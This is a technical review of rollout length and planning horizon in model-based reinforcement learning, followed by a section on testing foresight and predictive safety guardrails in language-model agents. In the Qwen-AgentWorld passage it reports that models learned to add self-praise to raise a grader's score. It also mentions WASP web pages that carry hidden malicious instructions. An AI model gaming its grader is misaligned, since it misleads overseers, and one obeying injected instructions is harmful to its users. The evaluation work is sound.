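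## Setting how many steps a planning agent looks ahead

An agent that considers longer plans depends more on its faulty model, because errors accumulate with each predicted step. Shorter plans reduce this dependence but leave out later effects, such as a water shortage months after a release.

Rollout length is only one of the settings that determine how far ahead an agent looks. Most agents also give later rewards less weight, and many add an estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends.

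### The discount factor as a soft horizon

A reinforcement-learning agent usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps ahead for 0.7%. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a discounted total, or *return*, of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9. Researchers therefore treat 1/(1 − γ) as the agent's horizon in steps. It is a soft horizon, because later rewards count for less and less but never for exactly nothing.

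An agent can plan with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate its policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that this can produce a better policy when the agent's model is estimated from limited data. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a small sample, and planned with a range of discount factors. They then evaluated every policy in the true environment with γ = 0.99. Policies planned with a very low discount factor ignored too much of the future, while those planned with a very high one suffered from the model's errors. An intermediate discount factor worked best, and the best value rose as the amount of data increased.

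Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. With γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal under some model. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, including some that look good only because of chance errors in the model.

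They also derive a limit on the loss. Let H be the task's horizon, h the horizon the agent plans with, and e a measure of the model's sampling error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

(H − h) + 2h²e

The term H − h accounts for the later rewards that the agent ignores, and 2h²e accounts for the loss caused by errors in its model. If e is the same for every h, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4e). Halving e from 0.01 to 0.005 therefore raises the best h from 25 steps to 50, but requires four times as much data.

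This limit is much too pessimistic for setting a real horizon. With 20 samples of each action in each state, it is lowest when the agent ignores the future, but in the experiments the agent did better by looking some way ahead. With an exact model, e is zero and a shorter horizon can only lose reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari relate the size of that loss to the environment's rewards and dynamics in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

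A lower discount factor can raise the average reward and still be dangerous. Suppose a release schedule will cause a flood in 100 days, with a loss of 1,000 units of reward. With γ = 0.99, the flood counts as a loss of 366 units today, but with γ = 0.9 it counts as only 0.03. An agent planning with γ = 0.9 would accept the flood to gain a tenth of a unit now.

### A guarantee that guarantees nothing

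Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO, an agent that learns its policy largely from rollouts in a learned model. They derived a lower limit on a policy's real return η from its return η̂ in the model:

η ≥ η̂ − 2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4rε_π/(1 − γ)

Here r is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's one-step error, and ε_π is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. Both ε_m and ε_π are *total variation distances*, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

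The formula has a square because errors accumulate. After t steps, a one-step error of ε_m can change the probability of an event by up to tε_m. Multiplying this by γᵗ and summing over all t gives γε_m/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and ε_m = 0.01, the model's error alone subtracts 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every return lies between 0 and 100. For a policy that earns a perfect 100 in the model, the formula guarantees a real return of at least −98, which every policy achieves. The formula is even more sensitive to changes in the policy, since an ε_π of 0.0025 subtracts another 100.

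Part of the problem is that tε_m keeps growing past 1, although no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. A tighter calculation assumes that the forecast has a 1% chance of diverging from reality at each step, and that the agent loses every reward after that. The expected loss is then about 50 out of 100, which is still a weak guarantee for a model that is right 99% of the time.

Total variation also scores a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. If a lake's level will be exactly 80 and the model predicts exactly 80.01, ε_m is 1, its largest possible value, even though the forecast is accurate enough for operating a dam.

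### The best rollout length on paper and in practice

MBPO limits the effect of model error by using *branched rollouts*. Each one starts from a real state in the agent's records, follows the current policy for k steps in the model, and stops. In the first formula Janner and colleagues derived for them, each extra step adds more than twice as much to the error bound as it removes, so the best k is zero.

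That formula assumes that a change of policy greatly increases the model's error. When Janner and colleagues measured the increase, they found that it got smaller as the model received more training data. They therefore derived a second formula that uses ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the current policy visits. After collecting terms, the real return falls short of the return from branched rollouts by at most

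2r [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ) ]

The term with γᵏ shrinks as rollouts get longer, because more of the agent's training data then reflects its current policy. The term with k grows, because the agent relies more on the model. Going from k steps to k + 1 reduces the one by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and increases the other by ε_m′/(1 − γ). An extra step is worth taking as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′, so the best length is approximately

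k = ln(ε_π/ε_m′) / ln(1/γ)

For example, suppose the policy shift ε_π is 0.1, the model's error on the old data is 0.02, and this error rises by 0.3 for each unit of policy shift. Then ε_m′ is 0.05 and the best length is 69 steps. If the error rises by 0.7 per unit instead, ε_m′ is 0.09 and the best length is 11.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best rollout length | Largest possible shortfall at that length |
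|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 steps | 658 |
| 0.05 | 69 steps | 1,690 |
| 0.09 | 11 steps | 1,989 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 steps | 2,000 |

All rows use γ = 0.99, r = 1 and ε_π = 0.1. No return can exceed 100, so none of these figures guarantees anything. Choosing 11 steps instead of none improves the guarantee by about half a percent. The formula explains why longer rollouts make sense with a better model, but the step counts it gives aren't reliable recommendations.

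The rollouts that worked best were much shorter than 69 steps. Janner and colleagues used one-step rollouts throughout training on some simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training, and on others from 1 to 25. Keeping the length at one step on Hopper preserved much of the benefit. They judged the Hopper model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the agent learned less from these than from shorter ones. With 500-step rollouts, it failed to learn effectively.

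One-step rollouts can be enough for a task that lasts 1,000 steps because they start from real states throughout the task. The agent also learns a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from each state, which lets it account for consequences beyond the rollout. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a similar agent without a model after 3 million.

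An agent with short rollouts can therefore still take the distant future into account. But a supervisor can't read the agent's long-term expectations from those rollouts, because the value function reduces everything after the last step to a single number.

### Stopping each rollout where the model is uncertain

MBPO's schedule gives every rollout the same length at any one stage of training, although a model may be accurate in some states and poor in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the planning horizon separately for each state, using a learned estimate of how much model error builds up around it. Later methods mostly use disagreement within an ensemble of networks instead of this learned estimate.

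Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, use disagreement to stop rollouts in their agent MACURA.

1. Start from a randomly chosen real state and let the current policy pick an action.
2. Have every network predict a bell curve for the next state. Measure the difference between each pair of curves and take the average.
3. If the average is above a threshold, stop the rollout.
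4. Otherwise draw the next state from one randomly chosen network, save the step as training data, and continue until the rollout reaches its maximum length.

MACURA learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier agents of this kind on simulated robots. Its theoretical guarantee covers a rollout only until either the predicted path or the real one leaves the region where the model is accurate. The agent can't observe the real path, so it checks the predicted one, and this works only if the two stay close. *Biased Dreams* reports rollouts where they diverged because the predicted states drifted back to familiar situations. A check on disagreement would have let those rollouts continue.

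A limit on disagreement at each step can also let through many small errors that add up. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, a method that keeps a running total of these errors. Infoprop also corrects a fault in the usual way of sampling, where each step draws from a randomly chosen network and the networks' disagreement adds to the randomness of the rollout. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) shows that such rollouts become more variable than the real environment as errors accumulate.

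For a state with a single variable, Infoprop works as follows.

1. Average the networks' predictions to estimate the mean of the next state and its aleatoric variance A, which comes from randomness in the environment. The variance of the networks' means gives the epistemic variance B.
2. Draw a candidate next state from one network. Candidates vary around the mean with a variance of A + B, which is too large by B.
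3. Treat the candidate as a noisy measurement of the state that the real environment would have produced. To estimate that state, multiply the candidate's distance from the mean by A/(A + B), then add a random draw with variance AB/(A + B).
4. Convert this remaining uncertainty into bits of lost information, and add them to the total for the rollout.
5. Stop if the loss at this step or the total loss exceeds its limit.

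If A is 4 and B is 1, the usual sampling gives a variance of 5. Infoprop multiplies the candidate's distance from the mean by 0.8, which reduces the variance to 3.2. The random draw then adds 0.8, bringing the total to 4, the variance of the environment. If the networks agree exactly, B is zero and the rollout loses no information.

Infoprop allowed substantially longer rollouts and produced leading results on several simulated robots. But it assumes that the networks' average prediction has no consistent bias, so neither B nor the running total includes a mistake that all the networks share.

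### When short rollouts cause overestimation

MBPO and MACURA keep collecting real experience, which can correct a value function that is too optimistic. Ni and colleagues studied agents that learn only from old records, and found that short rollouts can make such agents far too optimistic. Their agent, NEUBAY, estimates the value of an action with a rollout of H steps:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V(s_H)

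The model predicts the rewards r₀ to r_(H−1), and V(s_H) is the agent's estimate of the rewards after that. V tends to be too high because the agent picks actions that V overestimates and no new experience corrects the error. The formula multiplies this error by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, a five-step rollout keeps 95% of the error in V, while a 500-step rollout keeps 0.7%.

The agent also uses each new value estimate to calculate later ones, so the error carries over. Suppose that each use of V adds one unit of overestimation, and that each predicted reward is too high by 0.001 for every step since the rollout began. If R is the discounted sum of these reward errors, the overestimate b settles where b = R + γ^H(b + 1).

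| Rollout length | Final overestimate with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 99 |
| 10 steps | 9.9 |
| 50 steps | 3.8 |
| 100 steps | 4.7 |
| 500 steps | 9.6 |

In this invented example, rollouts of around 50 steps are best. Shorter ones rely too much on V, and longer ones on the model's rewards.

NEUBAY trains an ensemble of 100 networks and uses one of them throughout each rollout. The rollout starts from a recorded state and continues until the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, or until the task ends. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollout lasted 256 to 1,000 steps.

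Ni and colleagues then tried stricter cutoffs. Averaged over twelve sets of records from simulated walking and running robots, NEUBAY's normalized score was 80 with the original cutoff. It fell to 70 with a cutoff at the 99.9th percentile of disagreement in the records, 45 at the 99th and 23 at the 90th. In the runs whose scores collapsed, the agent's value estimates were far above the returns it earned. A cutoff at the 90th percentile would stop a rollout at one in ten ordinary steps, so if steps were independent, a typical rollout would last only about ten steps.

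The comparison somewhat favours the lenient cutoff, because Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings for it and didn't retune them for the stricter cutoffs. This difference in tuning seems unlikely to explain a fall from 80 to 23. A bigger problem for practical use is that they chose the settings by testing policies in the real environment, which an agent limited to old records may not be able to do.

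NEUBAY also did poorly where the records covered only a narrow range of behaviour. It scored 29 on a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, while the best model-based alternative scored 65. Long rollouts can reduce overestimation only if the model's predicted rewards are more accurate than the value function.

These results are compatible with MBPO's poor performance at 200 steps. MBPO had less to gain from long rollouts because it could correct its value function with new experience. Long rollouts could also hurt its performance more, because it used only seven networks and continued every rollout for a fixed number of steps regardless of uncertainty.

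### Adjusting rollout length while training the model

Developers also use rollouts to train the world model. The model predicts several steps ahead, using each prediction as input for the next, and training reduces the error at every step. Early in training, the predictions for later steps are so inaccurate that training on them improves the model little.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stop rollouts when an ensemble's predictions differ too much. They first train for 50 rounds on single steps and 10 rounds on full 32-step rollouts. At the end of this warm-up, they set the cutoff to the typical disagreement two steps ahead. After that, a rollout stops when disagreement reaches the cutoff, but never before its fourth step. Rollouts get longer as the model improves.

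They tested this on recordings of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, in simulation. In the table, an error of 1 is about what a model would get by always predicting the average state.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 |
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 |

The model trained on 8-step rollouts was the most accurate over 32 steps but the least accurate over 160. Adaptive training matched the 32-step accuracy of fixed 32-step training while using 72% fewer rollout steps. However, policies trained in the resulting models showed no clear difference.

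Zymla and colleagues also recorded how rollout lengths changed during adaptive training, then trained new models with the same sequence of lengths but no uncertainty check. These models were just as accurate as the adaptively trained ones. The improvement therefore comes from starting with short rollouts and gradually lengthening them. Measuring uncertainty helps by finding a good schedule automatically, but the experiment gives no evidence that the cutoff identifies which individual forecasts are reliable.

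### Why replanning tolerates a short horizon

An agent that uses rollouts to choose its next action only needs to forecast the outcome of the plan it is considering. *HaM-World* (2026) measures how plan length affects performance. Its planner tries 128 sequences of actions, uses the best 16 to generate better ones, and repeats this six times. It adds a value estimate at the end of each sequence and replans after every action.

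The table shows what happened when only the planning horizon changed, with the trained models left as they were.

| Task | Return at the usual 6 steps | Best horizon and its return | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 |

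The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Planning 20 steps ahead took three to five times as long as planning 6 steps ahead, and gave worse results on three of the tasks. *HaM-World* attributes the worse results to accumulating prediction errors. The search may also have got worse, because the planner still tried 128 action sequences at a time even though each sequence was more than three times as long. The agent had also collected its training data with 6-step plans, which may have made the model more accurate for such plans.

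Short plans can work because each new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one. In the earlier system, which enlarges existing errors by 10% a step, a forecast error of 0.01 after one step could reach 11.6 after 50. If the agent plans six steps ahead and replans after each one, no forecast it uses is off by more than 0.08, however long the task lasts.

The planner also only needs to rank the plans correctly. In 600 test situations, *HaM-World* gave its own model and the TD-MPC2 agent's model the same 64 candidate plans. HaM-World's model ranked the best plan first in 33% of cases and TD-MPC2's in 15%, compared with 1.6% for a random choice. Relative to the best plan, HaM-World's choices also lost about half as much reward as TD-MPC2's.

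Replanning doesn't help with consequences beyond the end of the plan unless the value estimate includes them or the agent can still correct its course once the plan reaches them. At Lake Mendocino, a safe release requires four to seven days' notice, which a three-day forecast can't provide even with daily replanning.

### Good one-step forecasts and bad long-range plans

Developers often choose a world model by its one-step accuracy, which is easy to measure. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) found that this can select a poor model for long-range planning. The study reimplements LeWorldModel, a latent world model, for TwoRoom, a task in which a simulated dot moves through two rooms joined by a door.

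Singh tested three trained models on the same 50 episodes. The goal was a position the recorded dot had reached 25 or 100 steps after the start. A one-step error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps ahead | Success, goal 100 steps ahead, 50 steps allowed | Success, goal 100 steps ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
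| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released by LeWorldModel's developers | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Models with higher one-step accuracy reached nearby goals more often, but the least accurate model did best on distant goals by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random. Allowing 150 steps barely helped them because they had failed by moving too far, not by running out of time.

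Singh suggests that more accurate models may lead the planner to choose very large movements because the planner scores only the state at the end of each plan, but the study didn't test this explanation. The models also differed in their input, with the two accurate ones receiving three past images and the inaccurate one receiving a single image. The results show that one-step accuracy isn't enough for choosing a model, but they don't show that it generally harms long-range planning, since the study compared only three models, each trained once.

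### Choosing a length

The following procedure combines these results with the tests from earlier sections.

1. **Decide what the rollouts are for.** Training rollouts supply experience to a policy or a value function, so they can start from many real states and be short. Planning rollouts have to rank the actions available now. A forecast used to approve an action has to extend as far as the harm it is meant to rule out.
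2. **Estimate the required horizon.** Plan once with the best plausible conditions after the last step and once with the worst. If the first action changes, the plan is too short, or it needs a better value estimate at the end.
3. **Measure the reliable horizon.** Compare forecasts with real outcomes at every lead time, using actions from the current policy or planner. One-step error isn't a substitute, as the TwoRoom results show.
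4. **Compare several lengths on the real task or an accurate simulator.** For example, try 1, 3, 6, 12 and 25 steps with several random seeds. Let the planner try more candidate plans as they get longer, so that a weak search doesn't look like a weak model. Choose the shortest length that performs about as well as the best one and also covers the required horizon.
5. **Add an uncertainty cutoff.** Set it from held-out forecasts by finding the disagreement above which errors usually exceed the tolerance. Record how long each rollout lasts and why it stopped.
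6. **Repeat the measurements** whenever the model, the policy or the data changes substantially.

If an agent can't predict reliably as far ahead as its task requires, changing the number of steps it looks ahead won't solve the problem. It needs a better model, a coarser quantity to predict, or an action that lets it correct a mistake later.

To check whether a rollout length is wrong, a tester can split each predicted return into the rewards predicted during the rollout and the value estimate at its end, then compare each part with what the agent actually receives. An overestimated total alone doesn't show whether rollouts are too long or too short.

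| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rewards are accurate, but the final value estimate is much too high | Rollouts are too short, so the agent relies too much on its value function | Longer rollouts where the model is accurate, or new real experience |
| Predicted rewards exceed real ones by more at each later step | Rollouts continue past the reliable horizon | A shorter limit or a stricter cutoff |
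| Longer plans often change the first action and improve the real result | The plan is shorter than the required horizon | A longer plan or a better value estimate |
| Trying more candidate plans makes the real result worse | The planner is selecting plans that the model overrates | Shorter plans, or a check by a separate model |
| Nearly every rollout stops after one or two steps | The cutoff is too strict, or the model is poor almost everywhere | A new cutoff based on held-out errors |
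| Nearly every rollout reaches its maximum length, including those with large errors | The networks share mistakes that their disagreement doesn't reveal | A fixed limit based on measured errors |

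## Testing foresight in language-model agents

To measure how far ahead an agent built on a large language model can foresee, a tester has to decide what counts as one step and what counts as a correct forecast. The agent runs commands, fills in web forms and sends emails, and it makes forecasts in sentences, such as "the installation will fail because the disk is full". A planning robot, by contrast, takes steps of a fixed length, and a tester can compare each predicted position with a measured one.

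### How a language model predicts the next state

A language model continues a text, so it can serve as a world model wherever developers can describe the environment in writing. In a terminal, the action is a command and the observation is its output. For a web page or phone screen, developers can list the buttons, fields and labels. For a household task, they can describe the objects in the room and the result of the last action.

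The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, write the prediction as

ô(t+1) = f( c, o₁ … o_t, a₁ … a_t )

where the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the actions up to and including the proposed one, and c is a text that sets the scene, for example by listing the installed software and free disk space. The history takes the place of the state. The model therefore can't know about anything missing from both c and the earlier observations, such as a colleague editing the same file.

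The team trained its models on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search and Android phones. The models first learned to predict the recorded observations, then to reason before predicting. In the last stage, their rewards came mainly from another language model that graded their predictions. The models then began to add praise for their own output to some predictions, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded, because this raised the grade. The team countered this with stricter grading and with checks by ordinary program code. If uncorrected, this fault could make a safety check too optimistic.

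A language model tested the models by comparing 2,170 predictions with the real observations. The best Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. A program's output mostly follows from files the model has already seen, while search results depend on what is on the web that day. Every prediction started from the true history, so these scores measure foresight only one action ahead.

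### Why the horizon is counted in actions

Most of these environments change little until the agent acts, and the time between actions varies widely. Researchers therefore count lead time in actions. Six actions might take ten seconds if the agent is reading files, or a week if it is exchanging emails. The counts aren't comparable between agents, because one agent may run a single script to do what another does in twenty clicks.

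Harm can also appear after the agent's last action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a project running by changing the computer's own version of Python. The project works, but the change breaks package managers and important services that need the old version. If the agent finishes its task two actions later, a forecast of those two actions may miss the damage. For decisions like this, the required horizon has to include some time after the agent stops.

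### A test for risk forecasts

A tester can check forecasts of risk against recorded runs.

1. Record many complete runs in a safe test environment, and label every action as risky or safe according to fixed rules.
2. Cut a recording just before action t. Give the world model the history, the proposed action and the safety rules, but nothing that came later.
3. Ask whether action t + h − 1 will break a rule, and which one. With h = 1, this is the proposed action itself.
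4. Compare the answer with the recorded label, and report the results separately for each h.
5. Count missed risks and false alarms as well as overall accuracy.

The last step matters because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded actions are risky, and the forecasts turn out as follows.

| | Really risky | Really safe |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as risky | 15 | 15 |
| Forecast as safe | 35 | 935 |

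The forecasts are right in 950 of 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 95%. But their *recall*, the share of real risks they caught, is only 30% (15 of 50). Their *precision*, the share of warnings that were right, is 50%.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* and also measured whether the model identified the right rule. They divided the number of caught risks for which the model named a correct rule by the number of actions that were either risky or forecast as risky, which is 65 in this example. If the model named a correct rule for 12 of the 15 risks it caught, it would score 12/65, or 18%.

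Zhao and colleagues ask whether each individual action is risky. In their example, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version containing personal details, and then acknowledges that the operation is complete. The correct answers for the four actions are safe, safe, risky and safe. If the question were whether anything had gone wrong by each action, the answers would be no, no, yes and yes. Someone approving the whole plan needs this cumulative answer. If each of six actions has a 2% chance of causing harm and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. If the risks aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

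The one-step test can also be too harsh. If a model predicts the leak one action too early, the test counts both a false alarm and a miss, even though the warning could have stopped the plan in time. Testers should therefore report both kinds of score.

A model can estimate the risk at action h directly, or it can first predict each action and result along the way. The second method is a rollout in words, so an early mistake can distort every later prediction. But it also shows a supervisor the steps the model predicts will lead to harm.

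The recording contains only one way the run could have continued, so a forecast scored as wrong at h = 4 may describe something the agent could easily have done. Since the model doesn't see the later actions, it has to predict the agent's choices as well as their effects. A tester can separate these two sources of error by giving the model the recorded actions and asking only for their effects. Running the agent many times from the same point would also show how often harm follows.

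### Risks beyond the first action

Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models in two environments, five in each. In HarnessAudit, the agent does digital office work under rules about which tools and data it may use, and the forecasts covered up to six actions. In IS-Bench, the agent does household tasks with physical hazards, and the forecasts covered up to three actions.

Several models caught fewer risks and identified the broken rule less often after the first action, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. In digital tasks, Qwen3.5-27B was worse at both at every later action than at the first, regardless of the rules it received or the forecasting method it used. At the sixth action, with the full rules, its step-by-step forecasts were more accurate than its direct ones but missed more risks.

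The decline wasn't universal. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively steady when it made direct forecasts, and some results in household tasks improved again at later actions. The mix of runs also changes with the horizon, which may explain some of the rise or fall. For example, a run that ends after three more actions can't be used to test forecasts of the sixth. Scoring only runs long enough for every horizon would remove this problem but leave fewer cases.

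In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap between near and distant forecasts. They gave three language models a state and an action and asked which of two observations came next. The wrong option was the observation from the same run that most resembled the correct one. The models chose correctly in 77%, 81% and 86% of 100 cases. The researchers then asked the models for the whole procedure for completing a task, and another language model compared the answers with a tutorial. Only 50%, 55% and 65% of the procedures matched.

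These two sets of figures can't be compared directly, because guessing would get half of the two-way choices right but almost none of the procedures. The second result may therefore be more impressive, but it rests on only 40 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. When the models could read relevant tutorials first, 85–95% of their procedures matched. Since the grader also judged the procedures against tutorials, this partly shows that the models can follow instructions.

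Mei and colleagues got more direct evidence by varying how many steps an agent simulated before choosing an action. Without tutorials, the agent's success rate stopped improving after about two steps and then fell, but with them it improved up to about three. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5, so these step counts may not hold for newer models.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the state of the task implied by a language-model agent's behaviour with the real state at each step, and found that errors came in clusters. This means that accuracy over several steps can't be calculated from one-step accuracy alone. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would be right six times in a row 74% of the time only if its errors were independent. An agent could also keep taking valid actions after its picture of the task had become wrong.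 For example, it might correctly fill in a refund form for an order it had confused with another. Its next forecast would then start from the wrong state, and checking whether each action was valid would not reveal the error.

### What happens when agents act on the forecasts

A *predictive guardrail* predicts the consequences of a proposed action and warns about the action or blocks it before the agent carries it out. Zhao and colleagues ran four agents under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts they could request and were free to ignore, and with a guardrail that checked proposed actions and could block them. By default, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster.

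In the table, safety and completion scores for digital tasks range from 0 to 100. The figure for household tasks is the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Agent | Digital safety: no forecasts | Digital safety: optional forecasts | Digital safety: blocking | Digital completion: no forecasts, then blocking | Household safe success: no forecasts, then blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
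| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

Blocking raised all four agents' safety scores in digital tasks, but three of them completed less of their work. In household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly benefited. Optional forecasts had little consistent effect. In digital tasks, agents changed their next action 88–95% of the times they consulted a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was 0–20%.

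Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also paired Qwen3.5-27B with two other forecasters and measured a new baseline without forecasts each time. The three baselines were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, even though none of them used a forecaster. A two-point change is therefore weak evidence of any effect.

The blocking guardrail also increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) used per digital task from 135,000 without forecasts to about 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. In household tasks, it roughly tripled the number.

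One simulated household task shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. The agent then proposed the same action again. This time the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

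### Safety gains from corrupted forecasts

To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues corrupted it in several ways. When they replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score in digital tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

The forecasts may still have been useful. The researchers replaced the explanation but kept the verdict of risky or safe, so the guardrail could still use the original forecast to block actions. The result suggests that blocking produced much of the safety gain, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to do its work.

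Reversing the verdicts as well raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut completion to 13.7. Most actions are safe, so a reversed guardrail blocks most of them, and the agent breaks few rules because it does very little. Another useful control would be to block actions at random, as often as the real guardrail does. If that improved safety just as much, the forecasts would not be helping to identify dangerous actions.

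Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a trial of the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This accurately shows the action's immediate result, as far as the safety checks can detect it. For Qwen3.5-27B, the trials were no better than normal forecasts, with scores of 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, they raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Better one-step foresight can evidently help some agents a lot, but both agents still broke rules, since a safe action now doesn't make later ones safe.

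### The gains reported for SafePred and SeerGuard

SafePred uses a language model to predict an action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, without simulating the steps between. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets advice and revises its action and plan. Chen and colleagues tested it with an agent built on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the share of runs that followed the safety rules rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where web pages contain hidden malicious instructions, it rose from 55% to 98%. The agent also completed more tasks.

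These gains are large, but most of them concern immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classify all the WASP attacks as short-term. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as storing passwords as plain text, the agent without a guardrail broke the rules in only three of 44 tasks (93.2% compliance). SafePred prevented all three violations. Without its long-term forecasts, compliance fell back to about 93%, which suggests that the forecasts mattered, but three cases are too few to establish much. These figures also depend on a language model's judgments of whether each run followed the rules.

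SeerGuard, which Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built for phone agents, looks one action ahead. It rejects openly harmful requests, then describes the screen that each proposed action would lead to and judges whether the action is safe. Yu and colleagues tested it on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They combined the harmful tasks completed and the harmless ones refused into a weighted cost:

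cost = α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused)

With α = 0.8, SeerGuard reduced the cost measure from 0.301 to 0.145 for an agent using GPT-5.1, and by similar amounts for two others. The costs Yu and colleagues report for several values of α imply that the GPT-5.1 agent completed about 13% of high-risk tasks with SeerGuard, down from 37%, but refused about 22% of low-risk tasks, up from 1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless refusal.

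SeerGuard's underlying world model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people. In another test, it identified 79% of unsafe runs, and 66% of its warnings were right. Half the runs in that test were unsafe. If only one in twenty had been, the same error rates would have made about nine in ten warnings false alarms. The model also saw each complete run before judging it, so this test measures its ability to recognize harm rather than foresee it.

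SafePred and SeerGuard provide evidence that a guardrail can make an agent safer on particular tasks. They don't establish how far ahead the forecasts are reliable, because a guardrail can block a suspicious action without predicting its consequences correctly. Zhao and colleagues' tests on recorded runs measure the forecasts directly, but not what the agent would have done after a warning. The two kinds of result are compatible, and blocking improved safety in digital tasks in both Zhao and colleagues' experiments and SafePred's. A developer needs both kinds of test, preferably on the same agent and tasks.

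### Agents that seldom look ahead

A good world model helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrongly pushed box can get permanently stuck.

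GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks and GPT-4o in 18%, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them. Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made performance even worse.

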